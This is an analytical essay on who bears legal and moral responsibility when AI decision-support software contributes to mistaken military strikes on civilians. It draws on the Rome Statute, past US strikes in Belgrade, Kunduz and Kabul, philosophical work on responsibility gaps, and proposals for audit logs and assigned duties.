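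An attacker clearly meets the Rome Statute's definition only if they know that the target is a school. The judges in the Galić case applied a broader standard, holding that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes recklessness but not mere negligence. The UN mission found that the United States had acted recklessly in Minab. Whether any individual could be convicted for recklessness there would depend on which body of law the court applied.

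A mistake of fact excludes liability under the Rome Statute if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable. If it was very foolish, judges may doubt that the accused really made it, but if they accept that an officer believed a school was an enemy barracks, she cannot be guilty of intentionally attacking a school. An aggregated output, such as a label reading "enemy barracks, high confidence", helps the defence because it shows why she believed this. It is better evidence of an honest mistake than an officer's memory of a conversation.

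The system's logs can also help the prosecution, for example by proving that the accused opened a note and read it for two minutes. This gives staff an unhealthy incentive to leave notes unopened. Some legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is unsettled how far the ICC would do so.

The older cases hardly address whether a commander who approves a long target list intends the civilian deaths caused by its errors. Suppose a general approves a list of 100 men for attack and knows that one name in ten is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the list contains no civilians is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. The general is practically certain that civilians will die by mistake. A prosecutor could argue that this meets the Rome Statute's test for intent, which is satisfied if a person knows that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course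 of events". The defence would answer that each strike was a separate attack, aimed at a man who was probably a militant.

No court seems to have ruled on this point. At one error in ten, the defence probably has the better reading of the text, because the crime requires directing an attack at civilians and the general was hoping to avoid them. The defence's argument weakens as the error rate rises. Nobody could credibly claim to have believed each target was lawful if three in four were not, and Wolf notes that an attack may be indiscriminate if it relies on a method with an extremely high error rate and human operators do not correct the errors.

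Machine error is also irrelevant to some of the gravest cases. Scharf and Bazzy describe Israel's strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. An experimental AI tool estimated his location from intercepted calls, and Israeli commanders approved the attack despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. On the facts they give, accountability looks fairly simple, because the software located Biari and people decided how much harm killing him would justify, although Scharf and Bazzy think the case shows how AI complicates accountability. The case would be harder if the software had predicted five civilian deaths, because commanders who believed that estimate would not have known that the harm would be excessive.

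Staff can be guilty even when the person who gives the order is innocent. The Rome Statute covers someone who commits a crime through another person, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. An analyst who knows that a building is a school but records it as a barracks so that it will be bombed could be convicted, while the deceived commander would not be.

National military law often covers more conduct than the Rome Statute. American service members can be court-martialled for dereliction of duty even if they were only negligent. An officer who skips a required check could therefore commit an offence without committing a war crime, though superiors usually decide whether to bring the charge.

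### Command responsibility element by element

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, command responsibility has several elements, all of which must be present. Because it punishes superiors for what they should have known, it looks like the obvious way to hold a colonel responsible when staff relied on bad software.

There must be a superior with effective command and control over the forces concerned. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, explains that this means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes. Rank alone is not enough, and ICC judges have looked for signs such as the power to give orders that people obey, to discipline or promote them, and to send them into or out of combat.

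Those forces must have committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.

To be held responsible, a military commander must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that their forces were committing the crime or about to commit it. The University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* quotes the stricter test for other superiors, who must have known or have "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. A civilian official outside the chain of command is therefore harder to convict than a colonel who received the same reports.

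The superior must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them for investigation, and the crimes must have been "a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control. Lawyers have long disputed whether this phrase requires proof that the failure caused the crimes. ICC judges disagreed about it in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whom the court convicted in 2016 and acquitted on appeal in 2018.

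Most cases about faulty software fail because Article 28 requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Suppose the colonel should have known that his staff's database was full of old entries. One of his officers relies on it and honestly mistakes a school for a barracks. The officer lacks the intent for a war crime, so Article 28 does not apply to the colonel. The words "should have known" refer to subordinates' crimes, and do not make it a crime for a commander to be ignorant about a building or a program.

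If the officers knew some names belonged to civilians and approved them anyway to meet a quota, they would have committed a crime. A colonel who ignored reports of this practice could then be liable even if he never looked at the software.

### Proposals to treat software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close this gap by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander must train subordinates, intervene to stop violations and punish offenders. For software, they say, training would mean testing a system and correcting its errors, and intervention would mean monitoring the system and being able to stop it. Since a program cannot be punished, discipline would fall on the people behind it. Commanders would be liable for what they should have known about the system, and the term "commander" would also cover developers, procurement officers and operators.

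This is attractive because it would punish careless use of a dangerous tool, which the current definitions of attacks on civilians do not cover. The threat of prosecution might also persuade commanders to ask about error rates before an attack.

Spadaro's objections concern autonomous weapons, but they apply at least as strongly to software that only gives advice. Command is a relationship between people. Military training assumes that soldiers have common sense and some basic morality, and the prospect of punishment can deter them, but none of this is true of a program. Other scholars have answered that a commander can replace a machine, withdraw it or restrict its area of operation, much as with troops. Spadaro replies that commanders can do the same with any weapon, including a rifle, which nobody considers a subordinate.

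Even if judges accepted the analogy, they would still have to find a crime, and a program cannot commit one because it has no intent. Scharf and Bazzy also write that decision support systems are not sentient and do not make decisions autonomously, which seems to undermine the analogy they need.

The Rome Statute requires judges to construe the definitions of crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy. That rule may not apply to forms of liability in quite the same way, but any defence lawyer would invoke it if a commander were convicted by treating a computer program as a subordinate. Rather than leaving the change to judges, member states could amend the Statute to punish reckless or grossly negligent attacks directly. That would be more honest than treating a program as a subordinate, but it would need broad agreement among states whose own officers might face charges.

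Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal would apply accessory liability to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. It fits the example of the general with the list better because it depends on what a person knew. But accessories normally help someone else commit a crime, and here again no one else has committed one. Almost any fast procedure also makes errors somewhat more likely, so courts would need to decide how much added risk is too much. Scharf and Bazzy reject the simpler solution of strict liability, under which a commander could be guilty without fault.

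The ICCBA, the bar association for counsel at the International Criminal Court, has asked the court's prosecutor to explain how intent, the forms of liability and command responsibility apply when an AI system is opaque or partly autonomous.

Spadaro still considers the existing doctrine of command responsibility useful because it helps define a superior's duties to prevent crimes. A commander who finds that officers are knowingly approving civilians as targets must stop them, whatever software they use.

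### State responsibility

Different rules govern the responsibility of states. According to the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Armed forces are part of the state, so what they do in that capacity counts as the state's conduct. Under Protocol I, a party to a war is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation if the case demands it.

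To hold a state responsible, a claimant does not have to find a guilty officer. The claimant can show, for example, that the state did not do everything feasible to verify a target. State responsibility therefore suits decisions that many people shaped. One agency may hold a note about a school, another may keep the old database entry, and a command may approve the strike without asking either of them. Even if none of the people involved knew enough to be guilty of a crime, the state can be responsible because they all worked for it.

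The threshold for state responsibility is lower, but there still is one. The duty to take precautions is a duty to make an effort, so a state whose forces checked a target properly and were still deceived may have broken no rule on verification. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake also excuses a breach of distinction. The claimant will also usually lack the records showing what the attacker checked.

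The main weakness of state responsibility is enforcement. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented, and the United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1986. Foreign courts usually grant states immunity for what their armed forces did in war. The main American statute that allows people to sue the government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat.

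The UN concluded that most civilian victims of the 2001 to 2021 war in Afghanistan had received no justice, reparation "or even acknowledgement", according to *Afghanistan war victims left 'without justice', UN says* (AFP, 2026). In October 2026, Human Rights Watch was still urging the United States and its allies to investigate alleged war crimes there and compensate victims, according to *HRW Urges US, Allies to Investigate Alleged War Crimes in Afghanistan* (Rahmati, 2026).

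### Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

Three American strikes show what usually follows a mistake about a target. In each, faulty or misread information led people to attack the wrong place or person. None of the strikes is known to have involved AI decision support.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and wounding 27. The CIA had proposed the target, the only one it nominated in the campaign, intending to hit a Yugoslav military supply directorate about 300 yards away. According to Zakaria's Reuters report on testimony by CIA director George Tenet, an intelligence officer had located the building with a land navigation technique unsuitable for aerial targeting. The embassy had moved in 1996, but *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000) reports that neither the map nor the databases showed it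 at its new site. Several stages of checking therefore repeated the error, much as the reviews of the Minab site apparently did.

After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, CIA director George Tenet commended a relatively junior officer for trying to raise doubts about the target, according to The Independent. The CIA dismissed one employee and gave six others administrative punishments. Swan (2000) reported that these punishments barred them from raises and promotions for a year. No criminal case followed. The early error protected people later in the process. The committee that reviewed the bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor advised against an investigation because the aircrew had been given the wrong target and senior leaders had been given wrong information by another agency.

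After the bombing, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, calling it a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid admitting legal liability. It also agreed to pay China $28 million for the building, subject to approval by Congress, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. China had suspended military contacts and talks on human rights, a means of pressing its claim that an Afghan family does not have.

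On 3 October 2015, the crew of an AC-130 gunship fired on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour, killing 42 people. Their intended target was an Afghan intelligence building about 450 yards away that the Taliban had seized. Mother Jones (2016) reported that the aircraft had flown off course and that, after technical and communication failures, the air and ground crews mistook the hospital for the target. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, which the aircrew could not consult in flight.

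The military disciplined 16 people and sent five of them out of Afghanistan, including a general whom it removed from command, according to Stars and Stripes (2016). Nobody faced a court-martial, although Doctors Without Borders had called for criminal proceedings. Investigators had found that some personnel broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, as DW's *US military* (2016) reported. According to PBS, they also thought the commanders on the ground and in the air should have known that the compound was a hospital. The Pentagon concluded that there had been no war crime because those involved had not known, a conclusion that depended on the distinction between negligence and intent.

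The government offered condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, including $3,000 for each injured person. The payment for the Belgrade victims had averaged $150,000 for each person killed or injured.

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days after a suicide bombing at the airport, the military had mistaken his white Toyota for another attacker's vehicle. People had watched the car for hours and interpreted innocent activity as preparation for an attack. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, attributed the strike to a series of errors, including a failure to notice a child just beforehand, and found no criminal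 negligence.

The two generals who reviewed Said's findings recommended no discipline, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice (Euronews, 2021). Pentagon spokesman John Kirby called the Kabul strike "a breakdown in process" (*No US troops to be punished over deadly Kabul drone strike*, Oman Observer). He may have been right about the cause, but people had designed that process and approved its result, and he treated the number of small errors as a reason to hold none of those people to account.

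The Pentagon offered condolence payments and relocation help, according to TRT World's *US offers to pay to relatives of Afghans killed*. Some survivors reached the United States after more than a year. The promised money had still not arrived in May 2023, according to The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023). There appears to be no later public report that it did.

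The number of deaths does not explain who was punished. Ten people died in Kabul and nobody lost a job, while three died in Belgrade and seven people at the CIA were penalized. Specific failures better explain the punishments for Belgrade and Kunduz, because investigators could point to a wrong method of locating a building in the first case and an aircraft off its course in the second. Outside pressure probably mattered too, since China and Doctors Without Borders could both keep a case in the news. Afghanistan belongs to the ICC, so the court could in principle have examined Kunduz and Kabul, but in September 2021 its prosecutor chose to focus on crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State.

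## Whether anyone is morally responsible for a shared decision

The Air Force inspector general found no criminal negligence in the Kabul strike, but a person can deserve blame for conduct that no court would punish. People who are not liable under the law of war, such as an official who left a database unconnected, might therefore still be morally to blame. Some philosophers argue, however, that a decision shaped by a machine may leave no one morally to blame.

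### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that a person acted with enough freedom, which a soldier lacks if someone else forces his hand onto a launch key. The knowledge condition requires that the person understood enough about what they were doing. An officer who attacks a clinic because she believed a forged photograph has control but doesn't meet this second condition.

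People can meet both conditions to different degrees, and ignorance excuses them only if it is not their fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson applies this to large organisations in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). An executive can be at fault without having foreseen which employee would skip which check, because some faults are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Outdated records and tired reviewers are surely faults of this kind.

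### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that someone should be responsible although no one meets the conditions. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create such gaps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour during use, and a neural network stores what it has learned in a form that nobody can read directly.
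3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict what such a machine will do in a particular case.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He accepts that nobody has ever been responsible for ordinary accidents. For example, nobody blames the technician on Earth if a remotely driven Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. But he worries that cases where nobody is responsible will multiply as learning machines spread.

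In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft that, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He adds the moral premise that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, since an enemy's life is worth at least that much. He then rules out three candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the weapon's limits, and they cannot foresee every choice of a machine that acts on its own reasons. The commander's orders influence those choices but do not determine them. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong, and he compares it to a child soldier, who makes real decisions but cannot fully answer for them.

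Sparrow thinks requiring human approval avoids the problem for a while, but he says a version of it returns when the human relies crucially on a machine's judgment. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. He asks whether the pilot is still responsible if an icon is wrong, but doesn't answer.

The premise that a machine cannot deserve blame still holds when a human makes the final choice, because it applies equally to targeting software. The premise that the commander lacks control mostly fails, because nobody fires until an officer approves the attack. It holds only where the officer has no real chance to refuse.

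The premise about prediction holds in a weaker form for a detector that engineers train once and then leave unchanged, since it does not alter itself in use as the lift does. The engineers cannot predict which building it will mislabel, but they can measure how often it mislabels buildings. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee what will happen in a single case. This seems too hasty, because a drunk driver is to blame for driving even though he cannot predict which pedestrian he will hit.

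The remaining problem is mainly one of knowledge, in which an officer chooses freely but relies on false information. Officers who relied on human scouts had the same problem, but a careless scout could be blamed. If the false report came from software, an investigator has to look at the people who built, tested and authorised that software, and may find that all of them were careful.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that whoever starts a machine makes the last human choice necessary for the harm, and so keeps control and can still be blamed. This shows that the person's choice was a cause of the harm and that the person had some control, but not that they knew, or should have known, what the machine would do.

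### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The problem of many hands can arise without a machine, whereas a responsibility gap can arise with one person and one machine. Thompson wrote in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Each may have contributed too little to deserve blame for the result. Thompson adds in his later article that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults.

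Investigators can make this problem worse by describing a failure vaguely. Thompson criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks, which chose not to assign individual blame and wrote that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. He recommends describing outcomes more specifically. Perhaps no single person is responsible for the bombing of the Minab school, but someone may well be responsible for never connecting the tool that held the analyst's note to the target database.

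The opposite mistake is to put too much blame on one person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that in complex automated systems the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank they used to infer it stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but thinks they took more blame than their control over the plant warranted.

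An officer who approves targets can easily be in the same position. Simpson (2024), in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming threats within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to permit it to fire. The operator is in the loop but has no time to judge any target. The navy could still hold the operator liable for a mistake and avoid corporate responsibility, which Simpson calls exploitative. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that existing human oversight of military AI is often only nominal, because incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermine it.

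Even well-meaning designers can create a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for an outcome they had little control over. *Don't blame me* (2026) points out that software can improve safety by limiting a human overseer to the options it considers safe. But this may undermine the moral responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer. If only one option is left, the overseer does little except go on record as having approved it.

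An inquiry that wrongly excuses everyone whose contribution was small or distant may also wrongly place all the blame on the officer who clicked "approve", because no one else is left.

### Five careful people and a bakery

Suppose a headquarters attacks a building at four in the morning because its software has labelled the building "military repair workshop, 99 per cent". It is a bakery, and the strike kills nine night workers. Five people contributed to the decision.

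- The developer tested the software's final labels on similar buildings in the region, found that 99 in 100 were right, and reported this honestly.
- The database owner had confirmed eight months earlier that the enemy repaired tanks there, and was due to check again after a year. The bakers moved in between the two dates.
- The analyst studied new images and saw trucks arriving at night. She also found military radio transmissions from the same spot, which in fact came from an army post next door.
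- The lawyer correctly advised that a military repair workshop is a lawful target, and that few civilians would normally be near one at that hour.
- The commander asked how old the evidence was, waited a day for another image, and then approved the strike.

The commander controlled the decision, and the others had some influence over it. But none of them knew the building was a bakery, and in this case none could reasonably have been expected to know. Under the two usual conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge, nobody deserves blame. This gap in responsibility doesn't depend on AI, because a clerk with a card index could have combined the same facts and reached the same wrong conclusion.

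Consider the same case with only the error rate changed, so that the developer's tests show three in ten such labels are wrong. If the commander received this figure and still attacked on the label alone, most of the blame is the commander's. The commander did not know that this building was a bakery but, like the general with the list of 100 names, could be practically certain that attacking on such labels would eventually hit a wrong target. A lawyer who read the same figure and kept quiet shares the blame. If the developer hid the figure, the developer deserves most of the blame and the commander perhaps none.

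In the next version of the case, the error rate is good again, but a week before the strike an aid group emailed a list of working bakeries that included this one. The database owner read it and meant to update the entry, but never did. He is now the only one of the five to blame. If he had 4,000 such messages waiting and had twice asked for more staff, much of the blame moves to whoever refused his requests. If the analyst had also read the email and assumed the database owner would deal with it, both are at fault, and neither can use the other's failure as an excuse.

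In the final version of the case, there is no warning, but the commander orders the analyst to finish the list by midnight, which leaves her three minutes for each building instead of thirty. With thirty, she would have noticed sacks of flour in one of the images. She now has much less control over the quality of her work, so the blame shifts to the commander who set the deadline. But perhaps no one is to blame if the deadline was justified, for instance because tanks from the workshop were about to join an attack on a town. If the analyst could have marked the building "not checked" but marked it "verified", she is to blame for that.

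Who is responsible depends on what people knew and could have done, and this can differ between versions of the case even when the software is equally opaque in all of them. The original case requires five careful people, a well-tested system and bad luck, so true responsibility gaps are probably rarer than Matthias suggests. The published accounts of Minab look more like the versions with a warning and a deadline.

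### Replies to the gap

One reply is that commanders accept responsibility for a system's errors when they decide to use it, as they do for artillery shells that land off target. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) similarly calls the human user of decision support "ultimately responsible", though it also assigns some responsibility to engineers. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, distributes responsibility across the whole chain of command.

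However, agreeing to answer for something does not give a person control over it. Sparrow objects that this solution may unfairly punish officers for what they could not control. An officer may, for example, have had no say in which software the headquarters uses. Thompson argues that leaders who publicly take responsibility usually suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for others at fault. Accepting responsibility in advance can usefully create a duty to explain and make amends, but it cannot make someone blameworthy for what was not their fault.

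Others reply that sharing blame need not reduce it. If two people push a car off a cliff onto a house, each is to blame for the whole result. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British training case produced with the defence ministry's research laboratory, takes this approach to a strike based on flawed data about civilian movements. It holds the developer responsible for the system's accuracy and the military organisation responsible for training and rules of use, while commanders remain "ultimately accountable".

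This works for the two people who ignored the email about the bakery, but less well when every fault is slight. If twenty people are each a little careless, each deserves some blame for that, but it would be harsh to call each one guilty of nine deaths. The blame they deserve may then not account for all of the harm, as Thompson says.

A third possibility is that the institution is responsible. An army can keep a policy, learn from its mistakes and pay compensation, so perhaps it can be to blame even when none of its members is. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the problem of "no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think it is hasty to conclude that no member is responsible.

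Thompson's objection is more practical. When an organisation is held responsible, individuals still bear many of the consequences and have to carry out any reforms. If only the organisation is responsible, its careful and careless members are either all equally to blame or all excused. He objects only to using institutional responsibility to replace individual responsibility. This seems right. The army in the bakery case may owe compensation because it ran the operation, but that does not excuse the database owner who ignored the email.

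The last reply is that some harms are accidents. Sparrow himself concedes that nobody may be responsible for some deaths in war. Simpson argues that a system can kill a civilian by mistake without anyone deserving blame if its expected benefits justified the risk. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem.

Institutions would like to call their mistakes accidents, but Sparrow argues that a way of fighting is wrong if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills. Calling a wrong strike an accident is an even weaker excuse when the error rate is known. Each wrong strike may be a surprise, but someone decided that the expected number of them was acceptable and should have to defend that decision.

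Simpson sets strict conditions in his discussion of autonomous weapons, and he extends the account of blame given there to decision support. The risk to civilians must be lower than it would be without the system and as low as the technology allows, and a force may not protect its own troops by moving the risk onto civilians. As with the legal duty to take precautions, only a force that has measured its errors could show that it meets these conditions.

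A blameless commander may still owe something to the victims. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that people who use violence to prevent a greater evil carry a moral burden afterwards. The bakers' families would have a claim to an explanation, no matter who was at fault.

### Good advice that nobody can explain

So far the machine's advice has been wrong. A different problem arises if it is usually right but nobody can tell why.

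In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the commentators. AlphaGo had calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Fan Hui, a professional player acting as a judge, first thought it was a bad move. Later commentary suggested that it had won AlphaGo the game. Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military decision support to show it too.

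In his example, software advises a commander to send a tank into a town, where officers would normally send infantry because tanks are vulnerable in streets. The software may have calculated that almost no enemy infantry are nearby and that a tank could quickly drive the enemy from positions blocking a vital bridge. But the commander may not be able to see this reasoning. The crew may die if she follows bad advice, and she may lose the bridge and more of her soldiers if she rejects good advice.

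Simpson argues that a commander may follow an AI system's advice even when it contradicts accepted military principles, and sometimes must. She cannot use those principles to assess such advice, so she can judge it only by the system's general reliability, which is mainly for the institutions that tested and approved the system to establish. If she uses the system as directed, she therefore deserves neither blame for a bad result nor praise for a good one. If her military knows that following the advice would achieve the objective better and at less risk to soldiers and civilians, she has a duty to follow it. A commander who demands an explanation risks other people's lives, unlike a patient who refuses a treatment that no doctor can explain and personally accepts the risk of a worse outcome.

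Filler also thinks that refusing AI can be wrong when it could reasonably reduce civilian harm. This is a fair challenge to anyone who always prefers human judgment. But Simpson's argument depends on the military knowing that the advice is better, which will be difficult to establish. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a later version of the program learned by playing itself 4.9 million times, but no army can fight that many real battles. Simpson concedes that training exercises cannot show whether the advice is better, because a real enemy adapts.

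A good overall record may also be a poor guide to whether surprising advice is reliable. Suppose 950 of a system's 1,000 recommendations were good, but only 12 of the 20 that surprised the staff were. A commander who receives another surprising recommendation should start by assuming a 60 per cent chance that it is good, not 95, and even the 60 is based on very few cases. Simpson writes that a commander can assess only the general reliability of the advice, but a command could at least keep separate scores for advice that its staff would have rejected.

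A commander can also check some facts without understanding the software's reasoning. For example, a drone could look for enemy infantry before she sends a tank into a town. If it finds them, the institution's approval of the software would not excuse her for sending the tank in anyway. Simpson's view that authorisation removes blame from commanders is therefore too broad, though authorisation may still excuse errors they could not have found.

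In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and J. David Thompson, a US Army officer, raise a longer-term objection. They draw on Aristotle's idea that people acquire practical wisdom by deliberating and acting. Officers who repeatedly defer to software may lose the ability to judge for themselves, even if its advice is accurate. They might then fail to notice when the software no longer suits the situation. But Ringquist and Thompson say it would also be imprudent to routinely ignore tools that could improve decisions.

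A commander may reasonably follow unexplained advice about how to move her forces if the system's surprising advice has worked well in similar conditions and she has checked what she can. Advice about whom or what to attack is different because a headquarters that bombs a building may never learn what was inside, whereas Lee Sedol could see within hours whether AlphaGo's strange move in their Go match had worked. If software labels a bakery a military workshop and nobody can say what evidence supports the label, the software's success at other tasks does not justify an attack.

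## Assigning duties and keeping records

When a headquarters bombs a bakery by mistake, blame depends on details such as who read an aid group's email about the bakery and how long the analyst had for each building. An investigator can establish these details only if someone recorded them. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct, after a strike, what the system showed, which data it used, who saw the result and what they did. Accountability requires assigned duties as well as records, because a log showing that nobody checked a building matters much more if checking it was somebody's job.

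### What an investigator would need

To find out why software labelled the bakery "military repair workshop, 99 per cent", an investigator would need:

- the data behind the label, with the time of each observation, the time it arrived and every later change
- the exact version of the software, including its models, thresholds, instructions and connected databases
- what each person saw on screen, including the order of the list and any warnings
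- what each person did, such as the files they opened, the doubts they raised and the options they rejected
- the result of the attack, and whatever people later learned about the building

A provenance log records how each piece of information was produced. The software gives every record an identifier. When it processes a record, it leaves the original unchanged and saves the result as a new record that lists the identifiers of its inputs. An investigator can follow these identifiers from a building's label, such as "bakery", back to the photographs it was based on. The World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general model for such logs, in 2013. PROV distinguishes things (an image), activities (running a detector on the image) and agents (the analyst who corrected the detector's label).

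Each record also needs two timestamps, one for when the fact was observed and one for when it was entered in the database. An investigator can then reconstruct what the database contained on the morning of a strike, even if someone corrected the entry that afternoon.

Engineers can make tampering visible with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Altering the file almost certainly changes the hash. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, a person who changes an old entry has to recalculate every later hash to hide the change. An inspector outside the command who holds a copy of the latest hash from before the change would still notice it.

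Engineers preserve a version of the software by archiving its model files and settings whenever either changes. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may write a different summary the second time, so the headquarters also has to save the summary itself. Engineers can test how often an archived model makes the same kind of mistake, but the supplier may retire it. Maven no longer uses Claude, for example, so an inquiry into its summaries from February 2026 would depend on whether someone had saved them.

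The Department of Defense has had a principle called "traceable" since 2020. As worded in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), it says relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of AI technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A developer could satisfy most of this with a good manual, without recording what the software showed a particular officer at a particular time.

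### Objections to keeping records

A full log would reveal how intelligence agencies collect information, and an enemy who stole it would learn what the system fails to detect. These risks are a good reason to restrict who may read the log, but not to go without one. Inspectors with security clearance can examine it, and a court or legislature could hold hashes of the log without seeing any secrets. Releasing the log is a harder problem, because the officials who control a classified record may also be the ones it would embarrass.

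Storing the records costs little. If each target's record took up 50 megabytes and a force processed 5,000 targets a day, it would store 250 gigabytes a day, slightly less than the video from five drones filming around the clock at 5 megabits a second. It costs more to connect old databases that weren't designed to share identifiers, and to pay people to read the logs.

Automatic logging hardly slows officers down, but writing explanations takes time. If officers spent one minute explaining each of 5,000 daily approvals, they would need about 83 hours a day, or three to four people on duty at all times. That seems reasonable for planned attacks, but a crew facing an incoming missile should write its explanation afterwards.

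The most serious objection is that people may keep records only to protect themselves. Officers who expect a log to end their careers will type "reviewed, no concerns" every time and share their doubts by telephone. More logging could then make the records longer but less honest. Civil aviation offers a partial remedy. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A command could similarly protect staff who report near misses, while still punishing anyone who falsifies a record. It could also plant false recommendations and compare how reviewers handle them with what they write.

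### Who should do what

Below is one possible division of duties. It gives each duty to people who have the means to carry it out.

| Who | Duty | Record that shows they met it | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owners | Recheck entries on schedule and act on reported changes | Date and evidence of the last check; the response to each report | Loss of authority to certify data; discipline for ignoring a report |
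| Developers | State tested uses and error rates; disclose known faults | Test reports, fault notices and archived versions | Contract penalties; fraud claims for false test results |
| Testers | Test the whole system realistically and again after changes | Test data, results and a signed list of approved uses | Loss of certification; discipline |
| Staff | Seek evidence outside the system and pass on doubts | Sources consulted, objections and replies | Retraining; discipline; prosecution for falsifying records |
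| Commanders | Know the error rate and set a pace that allows checking | Orders on pace and staffing; reasons for each approval | Removal from command; court-martial for dereliction |
| Political leaders | Fund data, testing and civilian protection; decide what risk to accept | Written directions, budgets and replies to auditors | Legislative hearings, funding cuts or loss of office |

In the version of the bakery case where the database owner has 4,000 unread messages, his log would show the aid group's email, and his two requests for staff would show who had refused him help. Without a record of those requests, he would probably take all the blame.

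In a memo published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Lawmakers and victims' families would then know who had to explain a strike. But that officer could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a database that someone else neglected. The danger is smaller if the officer's job is to produce the full record, including the names of the people who certified the data and the software.

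Somebody also has to decide how many errors are acceptable. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a panel at the first international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in 2023. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, told the panel that if others could not settle what accuracy means and what to compare it with, designers would have to. An engineer who picks a detector's threshold has no authority to accept risks to civilians on a state's behalf, so senior commanders and political leaders should make that choice in writing.

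Sanctions are weakest for political leaders, because the public may never learn what they decided. Requiring them to reply to auditors would help. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office warned about delays in replacing the American target database. If the defense secretary had been required to sign a reply, investigators would now know who accepted the delay and why.

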